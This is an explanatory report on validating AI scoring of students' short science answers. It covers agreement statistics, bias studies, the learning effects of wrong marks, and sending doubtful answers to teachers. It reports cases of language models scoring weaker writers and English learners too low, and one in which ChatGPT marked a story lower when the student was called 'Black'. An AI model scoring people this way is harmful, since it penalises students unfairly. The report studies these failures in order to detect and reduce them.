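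Comparing the average scores shows whether the machine is generally lenient. In the invented table, the teacher's average is 1.00 and the machine's is 1.02, so there is no sign of leniency. Testing organisations usually divide the difference by the standard deviation of the human scores, which gives 0.03 here. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe 0.15 as the usual limit. With 100 answers, the 95% margin on this standardised difference is about 0.16, so 100 answers are barely enough to apply the limit. With 30 answers, the margin is about 0.29.

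Equal averages can also hide errors that cancel out, so the teacher should check each score level separately. The machine matched the teacher on 73% of the answers the teacher scored 0, 55% of those scored 1 (partly correct) and 73% of those scored 2. In a sample of 30, though, only about 12 answers would be partly correct, so one changed score would move that percentage by about eight points.

### Very easy and very hard questions

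In another example with invented numbers, nearly every student gets a question right, and a teacher and a machine each mark 100 answers as pass or fail.

| | Machine: pass | Machine: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: pass** | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| **Human: fail** | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| **Total** | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Exact agreement is 91%, but chance agreement is already 86%, so kappa is only 0.35. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, and it also affects very hard questions, such as those in ASAP-SAS on which most students scored zero. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real example. Two examiners assessed 60 eyes to judge whether animals should breed. They agreed on 53, but 52 of those were "yes", so kappa was 0.18. In the paper's hypothetical rearrangement of those agreements into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

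The low kappa reflects a real weakness, which reporting only the 91% would hide. The machine passed five of the eight wrong answers, and finding wrong answers may be the reason for using it. The kappa is also very uncertain. The formula gives it a margin of 0.40 either way, because eight wrong answers are too few to show how well the machine detects them.

Some researchers replace kappa with a statistic that is less sensitive to prevalence. One is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which for two categories equals 2p − 1, where p is the exact agreement, so it contains no more information than p. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares several others. Two of them, the AC1-index and the B-statistic, are very close to the exact agreement when all the agreement falls in one category. A machine that passed every answer would therefore score highly on both if most of the answers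 deserved to pass.

A better remedy is for the teacher to collect more wrong answers from other classes' work, then report separately the share of wrong answers the scorer marks right and the share of right answers it marks wrong. Neither share depends directly on how easy the question is. If the extra answers are all obviously wrong, however, the scorer will look better than it is.

### PRMSE: correcting for errors in the human scores

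PRMSE, short for proportional reduction in mean squared error, estimates how much of the variation in true scores the machine's scores account for. Like Uto's method, it treats each human score as a true score plus random error. The definition is

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between machine and true scores) / (variance of true scores)

It equals 1 for a machine that always returns the true score and 0 for one that does no better than giving every answer the average score. Nobody can observe true scores, but the disagreement between two human scorers shows how large the human error is.

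In the invented table of 100 answers scored from 0 to 2, the teacher's scores have a variance of 0.60, and the mean squared difference from the machine's scores is 0.40. Suppose that a second person's scores correlate with the teacher's at 0.80. The variance of the true scores is then 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, and the other 0.12 is human error. Subtracting that error from the machine's squared difference leaves 0.28, so

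PRMSE = 1 − 0.28/0.48 = 0.42

The QWK for the same table was 0.68, so a standard for one statistic can't be used for the other. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question with a QWK of 0.86 and a PRMSE of 0.25, and note that PRMSE has no accepted threshold.

PRMSE helps most when human scoring was more reliable in one dataset than in another. In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, PRMSE for a single scorer stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 regardless of which people it was compared with, while the same calculation without the correction for human error ranged from 0.43 to 0.71. PRMSE can't correct for a misreading of the rubric that both scorers share.

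PRMSE also needs far more data than a school usually has. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 randomly chosen answers, each with two human scores, or perhaps 500 if the two sets of scores correlate above 0.65. With only 100 such answers and poor human agreement, some of their estimates were around 1.6, which is impossible for a true PRMSE. An exam board or a large school district could collect enough answers, but PRMSE is impractical for a single teacher.

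A scorer can have a high PRMSE and still be lenient. Casabianca and colleagues altered the machine scores on a language-test question until their average was more than a third of a standard deviation off, and PRMSE fell only from 0.99 to 0.85. Tian and colleagues report PRMSE figures of 0.73 to 0.86 for science, but these are hard to interpret. They note that PRMSE requires more than one human score per answer, yet they describe only one official score for each answer in their data.

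### Testing the machine against a held-out person

Calderon and colleagues designed the alt-test to check whether a machine could replace one of the human scorers, which agreement statistics don't show. At least three people score the same answers. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person's scores and the machine's with the scores of the remaining people.

Suppose teachers A, B and C give an answer 2, 1 and 2, and the machine gives it 2.

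| Teacher left out | Remaining scores | Matches for that teacher | Matches for the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gave 2) | 1 and 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Tie |
| B (gave 1) | 2 and 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Machine closer |
| C (gave 2) | 2 and 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Tie |

Over all the answers, the test calculates how often the machine does at least as well as the teacher and how often the teacher does at least as well as the machine. Ties count for both. The machine "wins" against a teacher if

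(teacher's share) − (machine's share) < ε

by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. It passes the whole test if it wins against at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests at once.

The allowance ε lets a machine pass while being somewhat worse than a teacher, because a machine is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the human scorers are experts, 0.15 when they are trained but not expert, and 0.1 for crowd workers. If the shares are 85% for the teacher and 80% for the machine, the machine wins with 100 answers and an allowance of 0.2. It does not win with 30 answers at the same allowance, or with 100 answers at an allowance of 0.1.

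The test usually requires 50 to 100 answers, and the standard version needs at least 30. It can be run with two human scorers, but it is less reliable because it then shows only which of them the machine resembles more. For a school with one experienced science teacher, a more practical option may be a variant that treats that teacher's scores as correct and compares the machine with less expert people, such as trainees.

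The prevalence problem can distort the results of this test too. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, people gave summaries the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. A small, weak model passed the test there because it also gave the top score nearly every time, while better models failed.

In many schools, different teachers score different classes, so no three people have scored the same set of answers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Each answer still needs at least three human scores, but they can come from different people. The test repeatedly replaces one human score per answer with the machine's and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. About 100 answers are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 varied datasets, the models passed in 35% of cases. The share rose to 47% when counting only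 each model's best prompt out of five, though some of that gain may come from picking the luckiest result. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human scorers agree at least fairly well, since otherwise there is no common standard for the machine to match.

### A check in a French middle school

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) used this approach on real science answers in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. They tested whether a two-hour workshop changed how students aged 13 to 15 used chatbots to solve science problems. Each of the 116 students in the analysis wrote six answers, which the team planned to have GPT-4o score from 0 to 2.

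The team first had people independently score a random sample of about 10% of the answers, or roughly 70. They had set criteria in advance for reliability and for whether GPT-4o was acceptably close to a human scorer. They measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works for more than two scorers. Alpha was 0.740 among the people and 0.752 with GPT-4o included. GPT-4o also won against every held-out person in the alt-test. The team used it to score the full set only after these checks.

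The order of work is a good example to follow, but the sample supports only a limited conclusion. With about 70 answers, a difference of 0.012 in alpha is far too small to show that GPT-4o improved the scoring. The team claims only that GPT-4o was not worse than the human scorers by more than the allowance. Each student's six problems came from a pool of twelve, so the sample held about six answers per problem, and GPT-4o could have scored the answers to one problem badly without anyone noticing.

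That matters less for this study than it would for a teacher, because the team compared the average scores of two groups, 11.4 and 10.3 out of 20, and random scoring errors don't favour either group. Averaging doesn't correct a wrong score given to an individual student.

### When to repeat the check

A check applies only to the combination of question, rubric, prompt, model and kind of student tested. A school should repeat it after any change to the model version or the wording of the prompt. Companies sometimes update the model behind a product without much notice, so the school should record the version it tested and ask the supplier about changes.

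After a model update, the school can run the new version on the old sample and compare the two tables. This takes minutes because the human scores already exist, and it is more sensitive than drawing new answers because any difference must come from the machine. When the students change, the school needs fresh answers from the new class to see how the machine handles them. A class with many second-language learners, or one that used a different textbook, may phrase correct ideas in ways missing from the old sample.

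Tian and colleagues recommend monitoring the distribution of scores and periodically comparing machine scores with human ones. A sudden rise in the share of full marks is a warning sign that is easy to check for, though it could also mean that the teaching improved. To compare scores, a teacher could mark ten random answers each time a class takes the question, before looking at the machine's scores. Ten classes would give a sample of 100, if nothing else has changed.

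## Who receives wrong scores and what they do to learning

An automated scorer can agree well with teachers across a whole class and still make most of its mistakes on the same few students. Random errors tend to even out over a term, but errors caused by the way a student writes don't, because they affect the same student on question after question.

### Weaker writers and English learners

*AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) tested this on 116 physics explanations by grade 9 students in Hamburg. In the task, two astronauts lose radio contact during a spacewalk. One shouts, but the other hears nothing until they press their helmets together. The students had to explain both observations in their own words, and wrote 35 words on average.

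An expert scored each explanation for understanding from 0 to 2, regardless of the quality of the language. The expert also gave a separate language score from 0 to 4 for vocabulary and sentence structure, not counting spelling, punctuation or whether the physics was right. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, then scored understanding ten times per answer using the expert's rubric. Nine scorers trained on the expert's scores also scored understanding, once per answer.

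| Scorer | Too low | Same score as the expert | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0% | 72.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0% | 74.4% | 10.6% |
| Nine trained scorers | 6.0–14.7% | 67.2–78.4% | 12.1–19.0% |

All eleven scorers were more likely to score an answer too low when its language was weaker. Each one-point drop in the language score multiplied the odds of too low a score by 1.3 to 3.9, depending on the scorer. Suppose a scorer marks 10% of well-written answers too low and gets the rest right. If its multiplier is 2, it will mark about 18% of answers too low when their language score is one point lower, and about 31% when it is two points lower. Only two of the trained scorers gave undeserved credit for good language.

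These multipliers compare answers that show the same level of understanding. Without that adjustment, they would have understated the bias, because the weaker writers in Hamburg also tended to understand less, and an answer that deserves a 0 can't be scored too low.

The eleven matching results are limited evidence because the link was statistically significant for only five of the scorers, and all eleven were compared with one expert's scores for the same answers to one question. If that expert was unusually good at recognising physics ideas in clumsy sentences, every scorer would appear to mark weak writers too low. A second expert's scores for about a third of the answers closely matched the first's, but the second expert had been trained on the same rubric. Earlier research found a similar bias in science teachers, so replacing the software with a teacher would not necessarily remove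 it.

Spelling seems to matter less than phrasing. Feser and Tschisgale review several studies in which spelling mistakes and minor grammatical errors had little systematic effect on the content scores that trained scorers gave. The research they review on language models is mixed. Some studies found that models gave more weight to linguistic features than human scorers did, while others found that content scores were equally accurate for native and non-native speakers.

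Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied English learners directly in *BRIDGE the Gap*, though with a fine-tuned BERT-type scorer rather than a prompted language model. They used five grade 8 questions from the California Science Test, each with about 200,000 answers scored from 0 to 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers across the test's questions and rarely got the top score. To simulate scarce data, the team trained the scorer on 1% of the training answers, about 1,400 per question. That sample would contain roughly 5 to 25 top-scoring answers by English learners, so the scorer was trained on very few examples of good science in a second-language writer's English.

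Human scorers had already given English learners fewer top scores. The team measured how much the machine added to this difference:

amplification = (gap in the machine's top scores) − (gap in the human top scores)

Each gap is the share of other students who got a 2 minus the share of English learners who did. Automated scoring widened the existing gap on all five questions, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of that gap. The effect is small, but the measure leaves out any bias in the human scores because it treats them as correct.

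GPT-4o rewrote the content of other students' top answers in English learners' phrasing, and adding just 20 such answers to the training data reduced the amplification on four of the five questions. On one question, amplification fell from 1.35 points to 0.50, while overall agreement hardly changed. This suggests that anyone who labels answers for fine-tuning should deliberately include good answers in imperfect English. None of these studies tested whether such answers also help as examples in a prompt.

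Telling the model to ignore language is an easier remedy, but it may not work. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 correct answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each one with grammar errors, in informal English and in non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored all the versions from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, style or informal language.

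| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Scores hardly changed in mathematics and programming. Only one of the 12 comparisons in those subjects was statistically significant, a loss of 0.4 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. The study had no science questions. Science questions that ask for one fact are probably closer to the mathematics questions, and those that ask for an explanation are probably closer to the essays. The essay losses may overstate the bias, since turning an argument into slang can weaken it.

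No one appears to have tested whether dialect affects automated scoring of science answers. Hardy cites research in which features of African American English triggered bias in language models, but that research used other tasks.

A school can look for such differences by making a separate table of human and machine scores for English learners. If only 14 of 100 checked answers come from these students, however, changing one score can move the rate of agreement between human and machine by about seven percentage points. Even a large bias could go unnoticed in a sample that small, so the school would have to collect extra answers from English learners.

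### One word about race

Hardy also gives an example involving race. ChatGPT scored the same third-grade story twice, with prompts that differed only in whether they called the student "White" or "Black". It gave the story 1 point out of 2 when the student was "White" and 0 when the student was "Black". It also described the spelling and grammar errors as "several" in the first case and "numerous" in the second.

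This single demonstration doesn't show how often such a thing happens. It compares only one reply to each prompt, and language models sometimes change a score by a point even when the prompt stays the same. The text was also a story, and the comments were about writing quality, not science. Still, a student's race isn't needed to score an answer, and a teacher can leave it out of the prompt, along with the name. The writing itself may still suggest the student's background.

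### Leniency towards weak answers

Language models have a reputation for being too generous with poor answers, but the evidence is mixed. The models that Tian and colleagues tested had difficulty giving zeros. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues review two earlier studies in which GPT-4 was too lenient, Chang and Ginter's on Finnish undergraduate courses and Kortemeyer's on introductory physics. Grévisse found that in medical courses, models were stricter than people in some subjects and more lenient in others. In the Hamburg data, GPT-4.1 scored answers too low five times as often as too high. In the biology tests by Gurin Schleifer and colleagues, the GPT models were fairly accurate on the weakest answers and did worst on half-right ones.

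The lack of a reference answer may explain some of this. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), found that models tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer. Those answers were written by other language models, so the finding may not apply to students' answers.

A second possible reason is that models choose the middle of the scale when the evidence is unclear. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) reports that models often chose "partially correct" for the difficult science answers in SciEntsBank. This makes scores too high for wrong answers and too low for right ones. Suppose that a scorer changes a fifth of the 0s and a fifth of the 2s to 1s. In a class with 60 wrong answers and 10 fully right ones, 12 scores will be too high and 2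 too low, so the scorer will look lenient. If the class has 10 wrong answers and 60 right ones instead, the same scorer will look strict.

### How wrong marks affected the next attempt

The fullest evidence on how these errors affect learning comes from college computing students, not from school science. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) studied an introductory programming course for non-majors at the University of Illinois. Students read a short piece of Python code and described in plain English what it did. A simple program trained on the words and word pairs in earlier students' answers marked each description right or wrong. Its accuracy was about 87%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the course's teaching assistants.

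The analysis covered 36 students who took an online survey and 29 who took part in interviews. The procedure had three steps:

1. Each student answered six practice questions in the survey or eight in the interview. After each answer the student saw the mark, some example answers and, for some questions, a diagram of the code.
2. To produce enough errors, the team set two questions to be marked right whatever the student wrote, and two to be marked wrong. The students didn't know this until the end.
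3. The students then answered a slightly changed version of every question, for example with "<" replaced by ">". They received no marks this time, but each correct answer earned a small payment.

This gave 448 pairs of a practice answer and a later answer. People scored all of them to establish which marks had been wrong.

An ordinary randomised experiment was impossible, because nobody can assign a student to write a wrong answer. The team instead drew a diagram of what might affect what. The mark affects how long a student reads the feedback. Reading time affects whether the student realises that an answer was wrong, and this affects the next attempt. The mark may also affect the next attempt directly. The team listed other things that could distort the comparison, such as a student's ability or the difficulty of the question, and adjusted for them in a set of regressions. The main one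 has roughly this form:

log[P / (1 − P)] = α + β(mark, setting) + γ(mark, expected grade) + controls

P is the probability that the later answer is correct. "Mark" has four values: right answer passed, right answer failed, wrong answer failed and wrong answer passed. "Setting" means survey or interview, and the controls are the student, the question, its position in the series and the student's confidence. To find the effect of a false pass, the team compared it with a wrong answer that was correctly failed. They compared a false fail with a right answer that was correctly passed. The model predicted these chances of a correct later answer:

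| Practice answer and mark | Survey | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, marked wrong | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Wrong answer, marked right (false pass) | 16.3% | 28.8% |
| Right answer, marked right | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| Right answer, marked wrong (false fail) | 36.3% | 61.7% |

False passes reduced later success in both settings. False fails also reduced it in the survey, which was closer to ordinary homework, but the difference in the interviews could easily be chance. Interviewees had to explain how they interpreted the feedback, and the team suspects that this reflection protected them.

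Li and colleagues conclude that false passes do more harm than false fails and recommend reducing them first. Their table doesn't obviously support this, since in the survey a false fail led to a loss of about 31 percentage points and a false pass to a loss of about 21, although the first figure depends on only 19 false fails. The case for their conclusion rests on what students wrote in later answers. Of the 23 answers that were wrong after a false fail, 22 still showed a correct understanding of the code. The students had mostly reworded a good answer and made it too vague. After a false pass, 60% of the wrong later answers repeated the original mistake or added new ones, so false passes tended to leave the misconception in place.

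In science the difference may be less clear-cut. A student who correctly writes that particles move faster in hot water, but is told this is wrong, might change the physics in the answer and not just the wording. Students would be most at risk if the scorer marked their good ideas wrong because of their language.

False passes made students less likely to recognise their mistakes in two ways. Students looked at the feedback for less time after a false pass than after a correct fail (a median of 6.8 seconds against 8.8 in the survey). Even with equal reading time, students whose wrong answers were marked right were less willing to accept that they had been wrong. Some compared a wrong answer with the examples and said the two were similar. The model's overall estimate was that survey students had a 75% chance of recognising a wrong answer when it was marked wrong and a 20% chance when it was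 marked right.

False passes harmed stronger students at least as much as weaker ones. In the survey, a false pass cut the predicted chance of answering the second question correctly from 45% to 19% for students who expected an A, and from 24% to 11% for the others. The weaker students' chances had less room to fall, since few of them would have answered correctly anyway. The stronger students also noticed false passes less often, perhaps because they were more confident.

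The estimates depend on the adjustments being adequate. The sample was small, and about two-thirds of the participants expected an A. The study measured success on a nearly identical question soon afterwards, so it can't show whether the harm lasted.

### Whether students notice

Students in the same university's course had already used a similar grader for homework and exams in 2020. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2021) surveyed 49 of them and interviewed another 22 for *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*. The paper's summary figure for the grader's accuracy is about 90%. The grader failed 10% of right answers and passed 15% of wrong ones. Because many of the answers were wrong, only 76% of those it passed were right.

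The students had almost the opposite impression. On average, they thought the grader failed 48% of right answers, nearly five times the true rate. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees had never considered that it might pass a wrong answer, and only one reported experiencing this. Students who believed the grader often failed right answers were more likely to find it unfair and to be dissatisfied with it on exams, but not on homework. When asked who might be at a disadvantage, students most often named non-native English speakers.

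Complaints are therefore a poor way to monitor a scorer. Students contest fails they believe are wrong, including some that are correct, but don't report false passes because they don't notice them. The instructor in this course had deliberately set the grader to favour false passes over false fails, believing that false fails did more harm. Li and colleagues cite this decision as an example of mistaken intuition.

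Evidence from school science points the same way. Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, in *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, studied grade 8 students who used a roller-coaster simulation and wrote an essay about height, mass and energy. These essays are longer than short science answers, but the program, PyrEval, checked them for six separate ideas, much as a scorer applies a rubric. Each student saw a chart of which ideas the program had found, then revised the essay. The researchers checked the first drafts of 60 students, which gave 360 decisions. The full table follows from the counts they report:

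| | Program: idea present | Program: idea missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: idea present** | 188 | 24 | 212 |
| **Human: idea missing** | 67 | 81 | 148 |
| **Total** | 255 | 105 | 360 |

The program was right 74.7% of the time, but it marked 67 of the 148 missing ideas (45%) as present, so the chart did not show those omissions. When a student had included an idea, the program marked it as missing only 11% of the time.

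Students revised in response to 22 of the 24 false fails (92%) but only 15 of the 67 false passes (22%). The paper emphasises this contrast, but a student who responds to a false fail is rewriting something that was already right. It is more useful to compare false passes with ideas correctly marked as missing, because both needed revision. From the published figures, students revised about 58 of the 81 ideas correctly marked as missing (72%), so a false pass seems to have cut the chance of a needed revision from about 72% to 22%. The students knew that the program made mistakes, and the chart showed its confidence in each decision, but evidently most still did not check the ideas marked as present.

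Dey and colleagues found no significant link between the number of false passes students left unaddressed and their scores on a physics test (p = 0.34). Students who left more unaddressed scored slightly lower. The analysis included only 34 students, who had also done other activities on the same topic, and was too small to rule out a moderate effect on learning.

The only other hint from science comes from a much smaller usability study of short-answer feedback, cited by Li and colleagues, with six participants. One of them did not notice that an answer had been wrongly passed, after ignoring the detailed comments.

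### Imperfect feedback or none

The usual argument for accepting these errors is practical. The instructor of the 2020 programming course, which had about 600 students, considered the grader good enough because it was about as accurate as the teaching assistants, staff could correct its mistakes on exams, and without it the students could not have practised this kind of question with immediate feedback. A science teacher with 150 students could make the same argument, since comments that arrive two weeks later, or never, don't help students revise.

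What students did and said gives some support for this. In the roller-coaster classes, 58 of the 60 students changed their essays after the automated feedback, and an earlier study by the same team found significantly more science ideas in the revised versions. About half the interviewees in the programming course said without reservation that the questions had helped them learn. Several praised the immediate marks and example answers, but others had simply memorised the examples.

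None of this shows that the automated marks caused the improvement. Students who reread their essays without any marks might also have added ideas. Li and colleagues compared correct marks with wrong ones, and Dey and colleagues compared students who all used the program. Neither study had a group that worked without the scorer, so neither gives an effect size for automated feedback against no feedback. Estimating one would take an experiment in which some classes revise with the scorer and similar classes revise without it.

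Controlled experiments on simpler tasks show that feedback can be inaccurate enough to prevent learning. In laboratory studies that Li and colleagues review, people who received inaccurate feedback on matching tasks were more likely to fail to learn them. Hirst and DiGennaro Reed (2015) found that the harm lasted for a while after the feedback became accurate. But researchers planted the errors in these experiments, and a grader that is 87% accurate may make far too few errors to prevent learning.

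A teacher without a scorer can still give every student a model answer straight after the question. The scorer therefore has to do better than a model answer alone, which is harder than improving on no feedback. The programming students got example answers whatever their mark was, but a false pass made them less likely to read those answers carefully.

The survey figures from Li and colleagues give a rough idea of how hard. For students who wrote a wrong answer, later success was 37.2% after a correct fail and 16.3% after a false pass. If a scorer passes a share f of wrong answers, the average success of these students is

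37.2% × (1 − f) + 16.3% × f

This comes to about 34% with the 2020 grader's 15% false-pass rate, and about 28% with PyrEval's 45%. The marks help these students only if a model answer alone would have left them below that level, which the study didn't measure. The percentages themselves also mean little because they come from applying results about Python to science. But the calculation shows why a single accuracy figure isn't enough to settle the argument. Two scorers with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many wrong answers they pass, and this difference matters most in a class with many wrong answers.

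A stricter pass mark would reduce false passes, as Li and colleagues recommend for practice work, but it would also produce more false fails. If the Hamburg results hold more widely, many of those would go to students who understand the science but struggle to write it down.

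## Sending doubtful answers to a teacher and other safeguards

A teacher who rescores the doubtful answers can reduce both false passes and false fails, if the software can identify those answers. In selective scoring, the program gives each score a confidence value, keeps the scores whose confidence is above a threshold and sends the other answers to a teacher. Funayama, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Preventing Critical Scoring Errors in Short Answer Scoring with Confidence Estimation*, propose judging a scorer by how many scores it can deliver without a critical error. They argue that this matches real use better than a QWK over all answers does.

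### Plotting accuracy against the share kept

An accuracy–rejection curve shows what each threshold would achieve. Drawing one takes a set of answers that people have already scored.

1. Sort the answers from the highest machine confidence to the lowest.
2. Calculate the machine's accuracy on all of them, then on the most confident 90%, 80% and so on.
3. Plot accuracy against the share kept.

Suppose the machine's scores for ten answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. Accuracy is 60% on all ten, 75% on the top eight and 83% on the top six. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, accuracy would be roughly the same however many answers were kept.

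The number of wrong scores left in the class also depends on how many answers the machine keeps:

wrong scores left = share kept × (1 − accuracy on the kept answers)

If the teacher rescores four of the ten answers and the other six keep their automated scores, one score is wrong instead of four. The formula assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes.

In the method from *Balancing Cost and Quality*, the school decides how much error it will accept, then picks the threshold that sends the fewest answers to a teacher while staying within that limit on a separate set of labelled answers. On ASAP-SAS and a Japanese dataset, the error in the final scores came close to the chosen limit in most settings.

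### Confidence from a fine-tuned scorer

The scorers in that study were fine-tuned BERT-type models, which calculate a probability for every possible score. The probability of the winning score can serve as the confidence figure. The researchers also tried a "trust score", which compares the student's answer with the labelled answers:

trust score = d_other / (d_same + d_other)

Here d_same is the distance to the nearest labelled answer with the predicted score, and d_other is the distance to the nearest one with any other score. If d_same is 2 and d_other is 6, the result is 6/8 = 0.75. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bexte and colleagues scored answers by their similarity to others and used that similarity as the confidence. Burleigh's review in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026)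 reports that work of this kind could eliminate serious errors on roughly half of the test answers. All these methods need labelled answers to the question.

### Confidence from a prompted model

A prompted model offers three signals that need no labelled answers, although setting a threshold still does:

- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks for the probability that the score is right.
- **Agreement among runs.** The program scores the answer several times and counts how often the most common score appears.
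- **Token probability.** This is the probability that the model gave to the word stating its verdict. Some commercial providers don't disclose it.

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested agreement among ten runs on SciEntsBank. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, the question, the reference answer and the grading guidelines. Before any selection, the model's kappa was 0.51 with two labels (correct or incorrect) and 0.34 with five. The last column of the table below is calculated from the formula above.

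| Labels | Agreement required | Share kept | Accuracy on kept answers | Wrong scores left per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% | 22 |
| Two | 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% | 16 |
| Five | 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% | 38 |
| Five | 95% | 54.0% | 64.1% | 19 |

With ten runs, a 95% requirement means that all ten must agree. Even when they did, 19% of the two-label scores were wrong. The signal did help with two labels: the stricter threshold sent the teacher another 12.6 answers per 100, of which about six had wrong scores, compared with about three in a random selection of the same size. With five labels, the signal was barely better than chance. The stricter threshold sent the teacher another 39 answers, of which about 18 had wrong scores, compared with about 16 in a random selection. The model's most common error with five labels was to confuse partly correct answers with correct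 ones, and it evidently did so consistently across runs.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared all three signals on seven open-weight models. It measured how many answers a model could keep if at most 10% of the kept scores were wrong. The figures are averages for the four larger models on SciEntsBank, where they scored about 78% of all answers correctly. The AUC is the chance that a right score has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means the signal is useless.

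| Signal | AUC | Share the model could keep at 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.639 | 31.0% |
| Token probability | 0.657 | 19.8% |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.550 | 0.4% |

A teacher using the best signal would still mark more than two-thirds of the answers. On a set of electronics answers the share was 17%, and on long chemistry answers it was 4%. Agreement among runs did so badly because the five runs were unanimous in 89.5% of cases across the study, so most answers had the same agreement score. For the other two signals, 86% of the values were above 0.8, so a threshold that sounds cautious, such as 0.8, may send very few answers to a teacher.

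Cong and colleagues got a much better result by combining signals. They used a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, on 4,562 SciEntsBank answers, and its accuracy was 0.704 when it scored every answer. They then trained a classifier on the three signals, the length of the answer and a measure of ambiguity. To measure ambiguity, they grouped labelled answers by meaning and checked whether similar answers had received the same label. When the system set aside the least certain 40% for a teacher, accuracy on the rest rose to about 0.90, whereas token probability alone hardly improved accuracy. The combined method leaves about six wrong automatic scores per 100 answers instead of 30. But the classifier learned from about 456 human-scored answers, a tenth of the same collection, so this was no longer scoring without labels.

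These tests on science answers used open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and newer commercial models may give more reliable estimates of confidence in their scores. Burleigh tested three small, newer commercial models on 2,100 yes-or-no decisions about conversations in which students discussed high-school mathematics with a chatbot at Khan Academy, an online learning organisation. Each model gave a confidence level for each decision, and the program passed the doubtful ones to a larger model from the same company.

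| Small model | AUC of stated confidence | Threshold | Share passed on | Kappa on kept decisions | Kappa on passed-on decisions | Larger model's kappa on the same decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.77 | 7% | 0.831 | 0.211 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 0.80 | 47% | 0.869 | 0.502 | 0.669 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 0.99 | 13% | 0.828 | 0.250 | 0.513 |

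Haiku did little better than chance on the small group of decisions where its confidence was low. Gemini Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, all close to certainty, so a threshold could separate its scores only coarsely. A threshold chosen for one model is therefore useless for another. Sending the difficult decisions to a larger model takes no teacher time, but the larger model's accuracy on them was still well below its usual level.

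Those decisions were difficult for people too. Haiku was less confident when the three human annotators had disagreed, and its AUC on these split decisions fell from 0.876 to 0.620. A single teacher who rescores the doubtful answers will therefore make some mistakes, so the curves overstate the accuracy of the final scores. The teacher should at least score these answers before seeing the machine's score.

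### Disagreement between models and refusals to judge

Disagreement between different models could also flag doubtful answers. In Zhao and Li's data, all three models shared 89 of GPT's 154 errors. Sending a teacher every answer on which the models disagreed would therefore have caught only the other 65, or 42%.

Letting the model reply "cannot judge" may be a poor way to choose which answers a teacher should check. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, a study of answers to general questions rather than student work, 79–89% of the answers given this verdict were correct. The verdict was also among the least repeatable when the researchers ran the same grader twice. A teacher reviewing these answers would spend most of the time confirming correct ones.

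### Passing on only the middle scores

A simpler rule, which needs no confidence figure, is for the teacher to rescore every answer that the machine put in the middle of the scale, since partly correct answers are the hardest to score. We can test this rule against others using the invented table of 100 answers scored from 0 to 2, in which the teacher and the machine disagreed on 34. As before, a 2 means the student can move on, so a false pass is an undeserved 2.

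| Answers the teacher rescores | Number | Wrong scores left | False passes left | False fails left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34 | 11 | 8 |
| A random selection | 36 | about 22 | about 7 | about 5 |
| All the machine's 1s | 36 | 20 | 11 | 1 |
| All the machine's 2s | 33 | 23 | 0 | 8 |
| All the machine's 0s and 1s | 67 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Sending the middle scores to a teacher removes 14 of the 34 errors, only about two more than sending the same number chosen at random would. Of the 64 scores left to the machine, 20 are still wrong, so the error rate falls from 34% to 31%.

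The rule does so little because it can use only the predicted score, not the true one. The program gave a 0 or a 2 to 18 of the 40 answers that deserved a 1, so none of those 18 reaches the teacher.

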